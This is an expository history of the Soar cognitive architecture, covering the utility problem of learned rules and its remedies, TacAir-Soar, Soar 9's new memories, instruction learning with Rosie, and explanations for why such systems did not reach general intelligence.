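ACT-R's second way of improving its rules, *production compilation*, resembles chunking on a smaller scale. It combines two rules that fire one after the other. Suppose one rule responds to 3 + 4 by retrieving the sum from memory, and the next writes down the retrieved 7. ACT-R can combine them into a rule that writes 7 as soon as 3 + 4 appears. The new rule starts with a low utility, and ACT-R has to learn it several times before it replaces the original pair. A Soar chunk works immediately and can summarise any number of rule firings in a subgoal. Laird notes that when his group tried to model human skill learning closely, they had to change Soar so that it also needed repetition.

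### The standard model of the mind

Despite these differences, the designs came to have much in common. Soar, PRODIGY, Theo-Agent and ICARUS all store what they learn from search so they can search less later. ACT-R also compiles slow reasoning into faster rules, but the reasoning need not involve search. In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", later renamed the *Common Model of Cognition*. They based it on what ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, Rosenbloom's newer architecture, had in common. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* describes it as an abstract specification for architectures that aim at human-like cognition.

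In Laird's 2022 account, the model has five main components. Perception and movement connect the agent to the world, and working memory holds its current situation and goals. *Procedural memory* holds knowledge of how to act, and *declarative memory* holds facts and experiences. In each cycle, procedural memory selects and carries out one internal action, which can change working memory, request a fact or start a movement. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in humans. The agent learns new facts, compiles new procedures and adjusts the numbers that guide its choices and recall.

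Laird does not list problem-space search among the model's commitments. The model has no separate module for planning, and complex thought has to arise from a sequence of simple cycles. An agent with suitable knowledge could use those cycles to propose actions, imagine their results and compare them, but the model does not require this. It also lacks Soar's impasses and automatic subgoals, which Laird treats as differences between Soar and ACT-R.

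The changes also contradict several of the eleven hypotheses behind Soar in 1987. A separate memory for facts conflicts with the hypothesis that all long-term knowledge should take the form of production rules, and the several kinds of learning conflict with the hypothesis that chunking is enough. Symbol structures remain, now accompanied by numbers that record how recent or useful they are. Laird and Rosenbloom had helped to formulate the original hypotheses, so Soar's opponents did not impose these changes.

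The Common Model covers only what its designers could agree on, so leaving out problem spaces does not mean rejecting them, and Soar itself still uses impasses and look-ahead. Newell could also have described each internal action as a step in a search with a branching factor of one. But ACT-R uses the same cycle without treating problem spaces as the basis of all goal-directed thought, so the cycle does not particularly support his hypothesis.

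## Why could learning make these systems slower?

Soar and PRODIGY store the results of search, which saves time only if finding the right stored result is quicker than repeating the search. Newell had noted that looking through one's own memory is itself a kind of search, and in the late 1980s researchers found that it could take longer than repeating the original search.

Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, argued that a learned rule is useful only if it saves more time than the program spends checking whether it applies. Rules that fail this test create the *utility problem*. Learning can reduce the number of steps a program takes but increase the time each step takes. Suppose a program learns to solve in 100 steps a problem that used to take 1,000, but the extra checking makes each step take 20 times as long. The program now takes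 twice as long to solve the problem. This can happen because one rule takes very long to check, or because the program has accumulated a great many rules that are each quick to check.

### Matching one rule is a search

Soar's *matcher* compares rules with working memory. Suppose working memory describes five one-way links between places, and the agent is at B.

```
B -> C
B -> D
B -> E
C -> A
D -> A
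```

Soar also has this rule:

> If the agent is at x, and x is linked to z, and z is linked to y, then there is a path of two steps from x to y.

The matcher starts with x = B. The second condition then matches in three ways, with z as C, D or E. The third condition leads to A from C and D, but leads nowhere from E. The matcher has built 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 partial or complete matches, called *tokens*. The example comes from *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990). Measurements on their version of Soar indicated that each token takes roughly the same time, so the number of tokens is a good measure of how long a rule takes to match.

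The matcher has searched a small tree, much as a problem solver would, but it can't use heuristics. Search control helps Soar choose between operators, but matching is a fixed process that Soar's knowledge can't influence. The matcher also can't stop at the first success, because it has to find every way the rule matches. Here it found two routes to A, although one would have been enough.

If each of D conditions can match in B ways, the number of tokens is B + B<sup>2</sup> + … + B<sup>D</sup>. Tambe and colleagues calculated this for a task called Grid, in which every point has four neighbours and an agent has to reach a point four steps away. Solving the problem one move at a time takes four tokens per move, or 16 in all. The chunk that Soar learns applies to any destination four steps away. To match it, the matcher follows every four-step path from the current point, which takes 4 + 16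 + 64 + 256 = 340 tokens. Chunking has therefore replaced a guided search in the problem space with a larger, unguided search in the matcher. Most of this new search is useless, because the 256 complete paths end at only 25 different points.

Even a machine a thousand times faster could match rules for paths only about five steps longer in the same time, since 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024. A better algorithm probably can't avoid this problem in the worst case, because conditions about links can describe any network, so matching a rule can require checking whether one network contains another. That task is *NP-hard*, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

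### Eight tasks before and after learning

Tambe and colleagues measured the size of this effect in eight Soar tasks. They counted the actions of the rules that fired, where each action is one addition to working memory, and timed the matching before and after chunking.

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Total match time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 11 | 6.5-fold | 7-fold | about the same |
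| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2-fold | 17-fold | 3 times longer |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5-fold | 17-fold | 1.2 times longer |
| Magic Square | 5 | 6.6-fold | 25-fold | 4 times longer |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 10 times shorter |
| Monkey and Bananas | 4 | 6.2-fold | 1.2-fold | 5 times shorter |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 5 times shorter |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1-fold | 2.2-fold | 5 times shorter |

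Chunking worked well on all eight tasks when measured by the number of actions, but in the first four the extra matching cancelled or outweighed the benefit. In Magic Square, where Soar has to place the numbers 1 to 9 so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum, five new rules made matching four times slower. Early reports of chunking's success had mostly relied on counts of decisions or states, which don't include the time spent matching.

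The main cause was conditions that could match many items at once, like the links in Grid. Soar also often checked conditions in a bad order, which accounted for half to three quarters of the matching work in the four slow tasks. Tambe and colleagues wrote a program to find the best order, but it could take an hour for a single rule. The number of rules was not to blame, since 2-Queens slowed down after learning three. Their length was not the main factor either, because the slow rules had only slightly more conditions on average than the fast ones (23 against 18).

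Researchers found expensive chunks in only these four tasks, out of several dozen in the history of the Soar project. All four are small puzzles, and R1-Soar, a much larger program for configuring computers, had none. The problem was therefore rare, but it was serious for a system meant to learn constantly and without supervision, because one bad rule could slow it down without limit.

### Keeping only the rules that pay

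Minton's remedy was to make PRODIGY calculate whether each rule was worth having. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, had already described ways to make the program selective about what it learned. The calculation uses three quantities: the average time c that it takes to test a rule, the fraction f of tests in which the rule applies, and the time s that it saves when it does. The rule is worth keeping if

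f × s > c.

For example, a rule that saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but applies in only one test out of 50, saves an average of 4 milliseconds per test. If each test takes 5 milliseconds, PRODIGY runs faster without the rule.

PRODIGY first estimated these quantities from the example that had produced the rule. If the estimate was favourable, it kept the rule provisionally and measured the rule's performance on later problems. The second stage was essential because a single example is evidently a poor guide to how often a rule will apply. Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, recount that in one set of problems Minton's program estimated 69 control rules to be useful, but measurement confirmed only 19.

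The remedy also can't help where the learning method produces no good rules. Etzioni (1990) noted in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that explanation-based learning fails to speed up some problem spaces, and argued that PRODIGY's success depended on finding explanations that are not recursive. An explanation is recursive if it contains smaller versions of itself. For instance, to clear a block at the bottom of a tower, a program must first clear the block above it, and so on up the tower. A rule learned from a tower of three blocks may then fit only towers of that height, so the program would need a separate rule for each height.

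Soar's designers rejected this kind of accounting. Soar could not examine its own rules, so it could not reason about how much computation they took to match. A fixed test built into the architecture would sometimes be wrong, and Soar could not override it. Tambe and colleagues raised the same objection to a time limit on matching, which might at a critical moment cut off a rule that controls an external device. They wanted a guarantee that every chunk would take little computation to match.

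### Restricting the language of rules

The guarantee came from limiting what working memory could express. In the original version of Grid, each point had four links of the same kind, so a condition about links could match in four ways. In the restricted version, the four links were called "up", "down", "left" and "right", so a condition that named one of them could match in only one way. The work of matching a rule was then at most proportional to its number of conditions, and the chunk for a four-step path took four tokens to match instead of 340.

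However, the restricted rules are narrower. A restricted chunk might cover only the path up, right, up, right, and Soar needs 25 such chunks to reach every point the original chunk covered. The restriction is still worthwhile, because all 25 together need only 100 tokens. For paths of ten steps, 121 restricted chunks would need 1,210 tokens, whereas the general chunk would need about 1.4 million.

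Tambe and colleagues compared total running times, in seconds, with the two kinds of representation. The numbers in brackets are the chunks learned.

| Task | Original, before learning | Original, after learning | Restricted, before learning | Restricted, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 28.7 | 34.6 (11) | 26.7 | 8.9 (86) |
| Grid | 23.4 | 12.7 (17) | 19.8 | 3.1 (142) |
| Magic Square | 13.9 | 18.7 (5) | 12.6 | 2.7 (5) |
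| Syllogisms | 8.5 | 0.8 (11) | 7.9 | 0.8 (11) |

The restriction made a large difference where chunks had been slow to match, and it did not hurt performance on syllogisms. But the comparison leaves out the time Soar spent learning the extra chunks, and the experimenters hand-picked practice problems to fill the gaps in its knowledge. A fairer test used 20 random eight-puzzle problems, with both versions learning as they went. The restricted version made more decisions, because its chunks transferred less well, but it took less time on every problem.

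The restriction also makes more work for the programmer. If a state contains three blocks, working memory can no longer hold them as an unordered set, and Soar must go through a list of them one by one. Converting R1-Soar took only two days, but the program used just four such sets. In some tasks the restriction doesn't reduce the total computation. If the task is to find a path from the root of a tree to any of its leaves, each leaf has only one path, so the general chunk wastes no computation. Soar would need a separate restricted chunk for every leaf, and together they could require as much computation as the general one. Even then, the computation would grow gradually as Soar met new leaves, instead of all at once.

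### A matcher for 100,000 rules

Even when each rule takes little computation, having many of them slows the system. In Grid, 142 restricted chunks more than doubled the time per action. Tambe and colleagues called this the *average growth effect* and hoped that parallel computers would solve the problem.

Robert Doorenbos, a doctoral student of Newell's at Carnegie Mellon, found a solution that worked on ordinary computers. Soar used a matching algorithm called Rete, which stores partial matches and lets rules share common opening conditions. It was one of the best available, but it still slowed down in proportion to the number of rules. *Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) explains why, using Assembler, a Soar model of a person putting components on a circuit board. Most of Assembler's learned rules begin with the same few conditions, and then each names a particular slot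 on the board. Whenever the shared conditions hold, Rete passes the partial match to every one of these rules, but the model is attending to only a few slots, so nearly all the rules fail immediately. Each failure takes very little time, but the number of failures grows with the number of rules.

Each step in Rete's network combines a partial match of the earlier conditions with a fact that satisfies the next one. The step cannot succeed if either is missing, so Doorenbos made the matcher disconnect it from one input for as long as the other was empty. The matcher could not disconnect both, since nothing would then reactivate the step. He proved that the matcher wastes the least work when it keeps the step connected to whichever input became empty first. The change doesn't alter which rules match, so the rules remain as general as before.

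Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, tested the full method on systems from a variety of domains, written by people with different research interests. Each system learned at least 100,000 rules. At that size, the new matcher was about a hundred times faster than Rete. The slowdown in proportion to the number of rules disappeared in all but one system, where it became much milder. The utility problem shrank considerably or disappeared in every system.

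This was a much stronger test than a few puzzles, although the systems learned from large numbers of generated problems. Doorenbos avoided repeating problems for one system, Dispatcher, which routed messages through an office, so that it would keep learning new rules. He also pointed out that selective learning, as in PRODIGY, avoids the slowdown from many rules by keeping a system from acquiring them, which is a poor strategy if intelligence requires vast amounts of knowledge. But his matcher does not speed up an individual rule that is slow to match, and he did not claim to have solved the whole problem.

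### Rules that cost no more than the search they replace

Jihie Kim and Paul Rosenbloom (1993) argued that some chunks are slow to match because of how Soar learns them. While Soar solves a problem, its search-control rules keep it on a promising path. Chunking leaves these rules out of a chunk's conditions, so the chunk covers more situations, but the matcher has to explore all the paths that Soar had been able to ignore.

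Kim and Rosenbloom's *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* later identified two further losses. When Soar reaches the same intermediate result in different ways during problem solving, it merges them, but the matcher processes each one separately. Soar also works out separate parts of a solution independently, but a learned rule puts all their conditions into one long list, so partial matches from unrelated parts multiply. If two parts have ten partial matches each, handling them separately takes 20 tokens, but combining them too early can produce 100.

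Kim and Rosenbloom changed the learning method and the matcher to preserve all this information. They then proved that, in the same situation, matching a learned rule never takes more tokens than the problem solving that produced it. They also built a standard form of explanation-based learning into Soar in place of chunking and compared its rules with their own.

| Task | Standard learned rules, compared with no learning | Bounded rules, compared with no learning |
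|---|---|---|
| Grid, six steps | 8 times slower | more than twice as fast |
| Grid, seven steps | about 80 times slower | more than twice as fast |
| 3-Queens | more than 10 times slower | 3 to 4 times faster |
| 4-Queens | ran out of memory | 3 to 4 times faster |
| Magic Square | could not finish learning | twice as fast |

In 4-Queens, a single standard rule generated more than eight million tokens. In Grid, making the path one step longer increased the slowdown tenfold, so a system might get little warning. An earlier experiment by Kim and Rosenbloom indicated that restoring search control alone was not enough. With search control included but the conditions still in one list, three-step Grid problems took an average of 1.42 seconds, compared with 0.46 without learning. Keeping the structure of the solution reduced the average to 0.34 seconds.

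The method requires major changes to Soar, and its rules are more specialised and hard for people to read. The proof does not cover Soar's overgeneral chunks, or how long a rule takes in situations other than the one that produced it, though Kim and Rosenbloom had not found a case where this caused trouble. It guarantees only that a rule takes no longer than the original search, so if the search took an hour, a rule that takes 59 minutes is good enough. This is still the right comparison for ensuring that learning does no harm, and the guarantee is possible even though matching is NP-hard in general.

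### Forgetting

None of this work had established what happens when Soar keeps learning. In 2003, Kennedy and De Jong ran it on long series of problems and recorded how often it used each chunk.

| | Physics problems | Classifying examples | Tank warfare simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks learned | 1,373 | 500 | 4,437 |
| Used at least once | 756 | 228 | 2,591 |
| Used more than ten times | 31 | 66 | 1,130 |

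About half the chunks were never used, so Soar spent time matching many rules that didn't help it. Kennedy and De Jong changed Soar to delete any chunk that had gone unused for too long. In the tank simulation, with a limit of 5,000 decision cycles, this significantly reduced the total time over ten runs. Deletion is fairly safe because it removes only learned rules. Soar still has the rules it started with and can work out a deleted result again, but it has to repeat the search.

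The experiments also showed that the number of chunks can stop growing. There are 5,329 possible problems of rearranging four named blocks, but in five runs Soar stopped learning after at most 76 of them because its chunks were general enough to cover the rest. In the tank simulation, it was still learning after 100,000 actions, though more and more slowly.

Kennedy and De Jong argued that Doorenbos had not eliminated the utility problem, because a faster matcher doesn't help if new rules give the system more options to search through. This can happen when a program learns new operators. It is less of a concern with chunks that only help Soar choose between operators it already has, such as the slow-to-match chunks that Tambe and colleagues studied.

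### Was the utility problem what held Soar back?

By the mid-1990s, researchers had a good remedy for the slowdown caused by large numbers of rules that were each quick to match, and a promising one for individual rules that were slow to match. Kim and Rosenbloom still listed combining the two as future work, so no tested system was protected against both kinds of slowdown. The first remedy mattered more in practice, because any system that learns for long enough will accumulate rules, while rules that were slow to match had appeared in only a few puzzles. The problem was therefore largely solved for the systems people were building in Soar, even without a guarantee that every possible rule would match quickly.

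Slow matching is a poor explanation for Soar's failure to reach general intelligence. If it had been the main obstacle, removing it should have made systems noticeably broader in ability. Doorenbos's systems could use 100,000 rules efficiently, but Dispatcher still only routed messages and Assembler still only modelled the assembly of circuit boards. A faster matcher did not help Soar formulate a new problem space or acquire the knowledge that its programmers had to supply.

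The utility problem may have done some indirect damage by discouraging people from letting their systems learn for long. But when Kennedy and De Jong asked Soar researchers why many of them ran it with learning switched off, the researchers said they were modelling particular kinds of problem solving and that chunking made Soar's behaviour hard to understand. They didn't cite speed. Doorenbos's systems each learned their rules within a single domain, so his experiments can't show what Soar might have done with 100,000 rules about many different subjects.

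## What became of Soar, and in what sense did it stall?

Faster matching did not address Soar's other shortcomings. In 1987, Newell and colleagues had listed six things Soar could not yet do: plan deliberately, acquire new tasks automatically, create new representations of a task, learn in other ways (such as from examples or by reading), recover from overgeneral chunks, and interact with an outside environment. Over the following decades, researchers connected Soar to the outside world and narrowed most of the other gaps, but made little progress on new representations.

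### TacAir-Soar

The largest demonstration that Soar could act in a changing environment was TacAir-Soar, a program begun in 1992 that flies simulated military aircraft. Its biggest test was the Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) reported in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise. The program could carry out most of the missions the US military flies in such aircraft and respond to new orders in flight.

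Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, described TacAir-Soar shortly before the exercise, when they expected it to control more than 200 aircraft at once. It then had over 4,500 rules, about ten times as many as R1-Soar, and these implemented more than 400 operators. Each simulated pilot received roughly the information available in a cockpit, but already in symbols. An altimeter reading arrived as a number, and a radar contact as a symbol with an altitude, heading and range attached. The pilot chose a speed, heading and altitude, and the flight simulator worked out how to move the control surfaces. TacAir-Soar therefore did not have to interpret images or learn to handle the controls.

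The developers took the knowledge from military experts and documents, which describe missions as hierarchies of goals, and organised the rules in the same way. For example, to intercept another aircraft, Soar might set up a subgoal with smaller operators, such as closing in and firing a missile. Here the subgoals carry out a known procedure, and other rules can interrupt it when the situation changes.

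In Newell's terms, the pilots were still moving through a problem space, with nearly complete search control. But they seem to have done very little search in the ordinary sense of trying out alternatives and comparing the results, since they often had to act under severe time pressure. Jones, Laird and colleagues attributed the system's performance to a combination of abilities, including carrying out complex goals and plans in real time, communicating, and keeping track of the situation, but they did not list look-ahead or learning.

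TacAir-Soar is strong evidence that Soar can apply a great deal of knowledge quickly in a changing environment, but much weaker evidence for Soar's distinctive ideas of searching at an impasse and learning from the result. TacAir-Soar's use of language was also narrow. The 1997 version relied on a large set of message templates, which worked between simulated pilots but failed with human pilots, who don't stick to the standard phrases.

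The program has since grown to more than 8,000 rules. Twenty-five years after the exercise, Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* still ranked the program and its helicopter counterpart as the largest Soar systems ever built. Laird also wrote that Soar had controlled more than 20 real robots and that some agents had run for 30 days without interruption.

### The changes that led to Soar 9

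Laird (2008), in *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, counted eight major versions of Soar between 1982 and 2007. Throughout, Soar kept all its long-term knowledge in production rules. Laird described several additions for knowledge that was cumbersome to learn and store as rules. According to Soar's release notes (2010), version 9.0 added reinforcement learning, 9.1 added a memory for past events and 9.2 added a memory for facts.

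By then, Soar no longer selected a problem space as a separate step, and the operators its rules proposed defined the space implicitly. This probably made little practical difference. In the eight puzzle, for example, a rule written for the task had named the only space available. But an agent would naturally have used this step to choose between different formulations of a problem, and dropping it suggests that Soar agents seldom had more than one formulation.

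The theory's central claim has also become weaker. In 1987 the claim was that problem spaces are the basic unit of all deliberate goal-oriented behaviour. The current Soar manual bases the design on the hypothesis that all such behaviour "can be cast as the selection and application of operators to a state", which is a weaker claim because one can describe a washing machine's programme in the same way.

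Reinforcement learning adjusts Soar's numeric preferences. After each operator, Soar moves its estimate Q of that operator's value towards the reward r it has just received plus a discounted estimate Q′ for the next operator:

Q ← Q + α(r + γQ′ − Q)

Here α sets the speed of learning and γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose a robot is approaching an object, and the estimated values are 2 for moving forward fast and 5 for the next operator. If α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and there is no immediate reward, the first estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × (0.9 × 5 − 2) = 2.25. Over many attempts, the reward for picking up the object raises the values of the moves that led to it.

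Laird argued that chunking could not easily do this, because it learns only when a decision reaches an impasse, and it adds rules but can't adjust existing ones. The change was an admission that an agent also has to learn from decisions that cause no impasse. However, it only partly fixes Soar's inability to notice mistakes made without an impasse, because the other preferences take priority over the numeric ones, so a rule that rejects the right move still prevails. This priority also lets a programmer forbid collisions from the start and leave only the safe choices to trial and error.

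*Semantic memory*, which stores facts, replaced data chunking. Data chunking had forced an agent to interrupt its task and produced rules that fired only on an exact match. With semantic memory, a robot can query its memory for a room that has a trash can, and Soar retrieves the best match. Soar favours facts the agent has used recently or often, and facts linked to the current situation, so an agent canoeing down a river is more likely to take "bank" to mean the riverside. Soar can't keep all its facts in working memory, because matching rules becomes slower as working memory grows.

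*Episodic memory* stores a snapshot of the agent's main state after every decision. An agent can find a past episode from a partial description and then replay what came next. Unlike chunking, which keeps only the results of subgoals, episodic memory also keeps experiences that had no use at the time. A robot asked to fetch an object can recall where it last saw the object, even if it had no reason then to note the location. Agents have also used these memories to predict what an action will do. The store keeps growing, however, and retrieving old episodes gradually takes longer.

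Soar no longer relies on symbols alone. It now has a separate system for images and three-dimensional layouts, which its rules can control and query. A purely symbolic description of a scene tends to leave out details that determine, for example, whether a vehicle will hit an obstacle. In one demonstration, an agent imagines the word WOW, turns the image upside down and reads MOM. Laird reported that with imagery Soar solved spatial problems orders of magnitude faster and with far fewer rules.

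Laird was most critical of how agents get their symbols. He wrote that few architectures can create new ones, and that each is "a prisoner of the original encodings provided by a human programmer". His remedy was a module that grouped similar perceptions and gave each group a new symbol. The module sped up reinforcement learning in early tests, but in 2022 he still listed a general way to learn perceptual categories among the things Soar lacked.

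None of these additions required a new decision cycle. The new modules put their results into working memory, where rules respond to them as before. But Soar no longer relied on one long-term memory and one learning mechanism. According to Laird, it had taken nearly twenty years to study such basic abilities because "our architectures are prisoners of the tasks we study". Most research had used short tasks like those in a psychology laboratory, where an agent has little need for a personal history.

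### Learning a task from a teacher

In 1993, Scott Huffman's Instructo-Soar learned new procedures from instructions in natural language. Its successor, Rosie, dating from 2011, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and river-crossing and sliding-tile puzzles. The teacher explains the goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure, and any special terms, such as "captured". Rosie is designed to generalise from a single lesson. It has also learned to make deliveries with a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol rooms and raise the alarm if there is a fire. Chunking makes it faster at these tasks with practice.

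A teacher gives Rosie much the same information that Soar's designers once wrote into seven rules for the eight puzzle. This is progress, because the teacher doesn't have to program and Rosie can take on a new task while running. But a person still has to decide the goal and the legal moves. Rosie also starts with a lot of built-in knowledge and handles only restricted English, and other Soar agents do not automatically share its language abilities. Laird acknowledged that it can't progress very far without close human guidance, because it cannot form new abstract concepts or operators by itself.

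### The list of 1987, thirty-five years later

Soar can now plan, although it has no separate planning module. A robot choosing between neighbouring rooms, for example, can look ahead until it finds a route to its destination. It needs a model of what its actions do, which a programmer can supply as rules. Since 2020, Steven Jones has been developing a way for agents to learn such models from episodic memory. The agent then plans by means-ends analysis, as GPS did.

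Researchers have tried both to correct overgeneral chunks and to prevent them. Doug Pearson's IMPROV (1995) detected conflicts between an agent's knowledge and what it observed, and used them to correct its knowledge of what actions do. More recently, Mazin Assanie redesigned chunking so that each rule would be correct relative to the reasoning that produced it. A rule learned from mistaken reasoning will also be mistaken, so agents still need a way to correct what they learn.

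| Gap in 1987 | Later work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction with the outside world | Perception and action in every cycle, robots, TacAir-Soar | Learning to recognise new kinds of things |
| Deliberate planning | Look-ahead using imagery, memories and rules | Models of actions that every agent learns for itself |
| Recovery from overgeneral chunks | IMPROV, redesigned chunking | A general way to find and correct mistaken knowledge |
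| Other kinds of learning | Reinforcement learning, episodic memory, instruction | Automatic learning of facts |
| Acquiring new tasks | Instructo-Soar, Rosie | Learning a task without a teacher |
| Creating representations | Terms defined by a teacher, experiments with clustering | Inventing abstract concepts and operators |

In the 2022 *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird graded Soar on 15 abilities that he considered important for human-like agents. He gave it eight grades of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no", which were for having a sense of self and a stock of commonsense knowledge. Nine of the abilities came from a list on which Newell had graded Soar in 1990. Laird raised Newell's grades for using language and for taking part in a social community from "no" to "partial". He lowered the grade for learning from "yes" to "partial", partly because agents don't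 learn new tasks from scratch.

Laird doubted that eight passes out of 15 meant Soar was more than halfway to general intelligence. He pointed out that researchers tend to treat an ability that works on several tasks as if it would work on all of them, and that a harsher judge would change many of the passes to "partial". After 40 years of work on Soar, he still felt that essential elements were missing. The most important was that Soar could not "bootstrap" itself from its architecture and some innate knowledge into a capable agent across many tasks. This ability is close to what the 1987 list called acquiring tasks and creating representations.

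### Soar as a theory of the human mind

Newell also wanted Soar to explain human thought. He argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* that psychology had produced many small theories, each fitted to a narrow set of experiments, and that it was time to explain many kinds of behaviour with one set of mechanisms. A researcher who changed such a theory's account of memory to fit one experiment would also have to check how the change affected its accounts of reading, problem solving and practice. Newell proposed Soar as a candidate. He died in 1992, two years after the book appeared.

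Cooper and Shallice had objected that Soar was poorly specified as a psychological theory, and Newell's general reply to critics was that they should judge a research programme by its growth. Soar did grow in breadth. In 1993, Richard Lewis used it to build a theory of how people understand sentences. A year later, NTD-Soar combined language, vision and decision making in a model of the NASA official who directs tests before a Space Shuttle launch. These were the kind of integrated models Newell had hoped for, although building them did not show that the human mind works the same way.

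Military experts judged TacAir-Soar by its manoeuvres, weapons use and radio messages, and accepted behaviour that fitted a plausible plan. Jones and Laird acknowledged that a program could pass such a test without reasoning like a pilot, but argued that realistic instruments, controls and time limits had left few ways to design TacAir-Soar and had made the design closer to how pilots think. To their surprise, changes they made to save computing time also seemed to make the model more psychologically plausible.

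The argument has some force, since a model that has to work under a pilot's constraints is less arbitrary than one without them. However, the developers themselves judged which changes were plausible. Different internal designs can produce the same manoeuvres, so a stronger test would compare the model's errors and reaction times with those of real pilots.

Later work compared Soar with people more precisely. In the Remote Associates Test, a person sees three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them, here "cheese". Laird reported that the best Soar model accounted for 98% of the variation in how difficult people found the problems. This impressive fit supports Soar's semantic memory more than its original theory. The model repeatedly retrieves word associations from a large store, and the way activation spreads between related words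 comes from ACT-R, so someone who rejected the problem-space hypothesis could still accept the result.

Newell's call for unified theories has had more lasting influence than his choice of Soar as a candidate for one. In 2003, Anderson and Lebiere used his criteria to grade ACT-R and neural networks. ACT-R is used mainly to model human behaviour and relate it to the brain, while most work on Soar now aims to build AI agents. The criticism that Soar was underspecified therefore matters less to the project than it did in the 1990s, but later models have not really resolved it.

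### Soar in 2025 and 2026

Soar has stalled as a route to general intelligence, but people have not abandoned it. The Soar website still states the aim in nearly the same words as the 1987 paper, which is to build a system that handles the full range of tasks, "from highly routine to extremely difficult, open-ended problems". Soar has gained many abilities since then, yet its agents still depend on people to formulate each new kind of task. Laird concluded in a 2022 review of the field that large gaps remained in researchers' ability to build agents that learn new tasks without heavy human supervision.

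The software is still free and in use. SoarGroup's *Releases* describes version 9.6.3, from July 2024, as a maintenance release with bug fixes and better programming tools but no major new features. The Soar home page announced a workshop at the University of Michigan in May 2025 and a new package for connecting Soar to ROS2, a widely used set of robotics software. Laird co-directs the Center for Integrated Cognition, where he and Robert Wray continue to develop the architecture.

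The project's bibliography, *Publications*, has 17 entries for 2025 and four for 2026. Several are by groups that had no part in Soar's original development and have applied it to factory assistance, lane changes in self-driving cars and cooperation between drones. Other researchers are translating Soar models into a form that lets them formally verify an agent's behaviour, which is easier to attempt when the agent's knowledge consists of explicit rules. Some recent work combines Soar with language models.

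These applications show that Soar is still useful, but each is limited to a particular domain, as R1-Soar and TacAir-Soar were. Work on the general theory also continues. In 2025 and 2026, Laird, Lebiere, Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco published proposals for adding metacognition, an agent's ability to reason about its own reasoning, to the Common Model. In 2022, Laird had rated Soar only "partial" on that ability.

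## Why did general intelligence not follow?

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why programs like Soar did not become generally intelligent. Some attribute the failure to search itself, others to the material that people prepared by hand for the program to search, and others to the scale of the computing and effort. The difference matters because a later system could search without depending on hand-written rules. Slow matching is not among the explanations, because that problem was largely solved and Soar became no more general.

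| Explanation | Expected result if it is right | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Programs knew too little | A program with enough everyday knowledge becomes general | The hand-built material |
| Nobody explained where problem spaces come from | Soar does well on tasks that people set up for it and badly at setting up new ones | The hand-built material |
| Intelligent action is not mainly search | Programs without plans or inner models overtake Soar | Search itself |
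| Hand-built structure loses to computing power | Methods that turn computing into skill overtake Soar | The hand-built material, and scale |
| Circumstances were unfavourable | A similar project with steady leadership and money gets further | The scale of the effort |

### Too little knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum, who helped build the chemistry program DENDRAL, thought AI researchers paid too much attention to reasoning methods. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) set out the *knowledge principle*, which holds that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of the subject, and that general methods contribute much less.

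In the main example, DENDRAL had to work out how 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom fit together. Each additional source of knowledge left fewer structures to consider.

| Source added | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
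| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

When only one candidate is left, the order of the search no longer matters. The last step is less impressive than it looks, because its rules also gave DENDRAL a new kind of measurement to work from. The earlier sources had cut the number of candidates about fortyfold.

Newell would have agreed that knowledge reduces search, but he disagreed with Lenat and Feigenbaum about what AI still lacked. They proposed that intelligence needs no sophisticated control structure beyond those already known, which would leave little for a project like Soar to discover. They pointed out that R1, the expert system that Soar's designers partly rebuilt, had a very simple control structure.

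Expert systems were not general either. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A person in an unfamiliar situation can fall back on common sense or on an analogy with something quite different, so they concluded that a general program needs most of what everybody knows. They did not expect it to learn this from scratch, because a program that knows little learns slowly. Lenat had drawn that lesson from AM and Eurisko, his two programs that searched for new concepts. He decided that they were limited by a lack of everyday knowledge, rather than by computing time, as he had expected, or by a need for new representations, as he had hoped.

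Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2017), in *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, described architectures like Soar as "general structures without a general content". They noted that Soar agents have only the knowledge that somebody built for a particular task or that the agents learned from one. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, added that Laird had acknowledged the problem in 2012 and that they knew of no published progress since. Some of this is self-criticism, since Lebiere is a leading developer of ACT-R, another cognitive architecture. Lieto, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Higher-level Constraints of the CMC*, likewise wrote that their field had systematically played down knowledge in favour of mechanisms.

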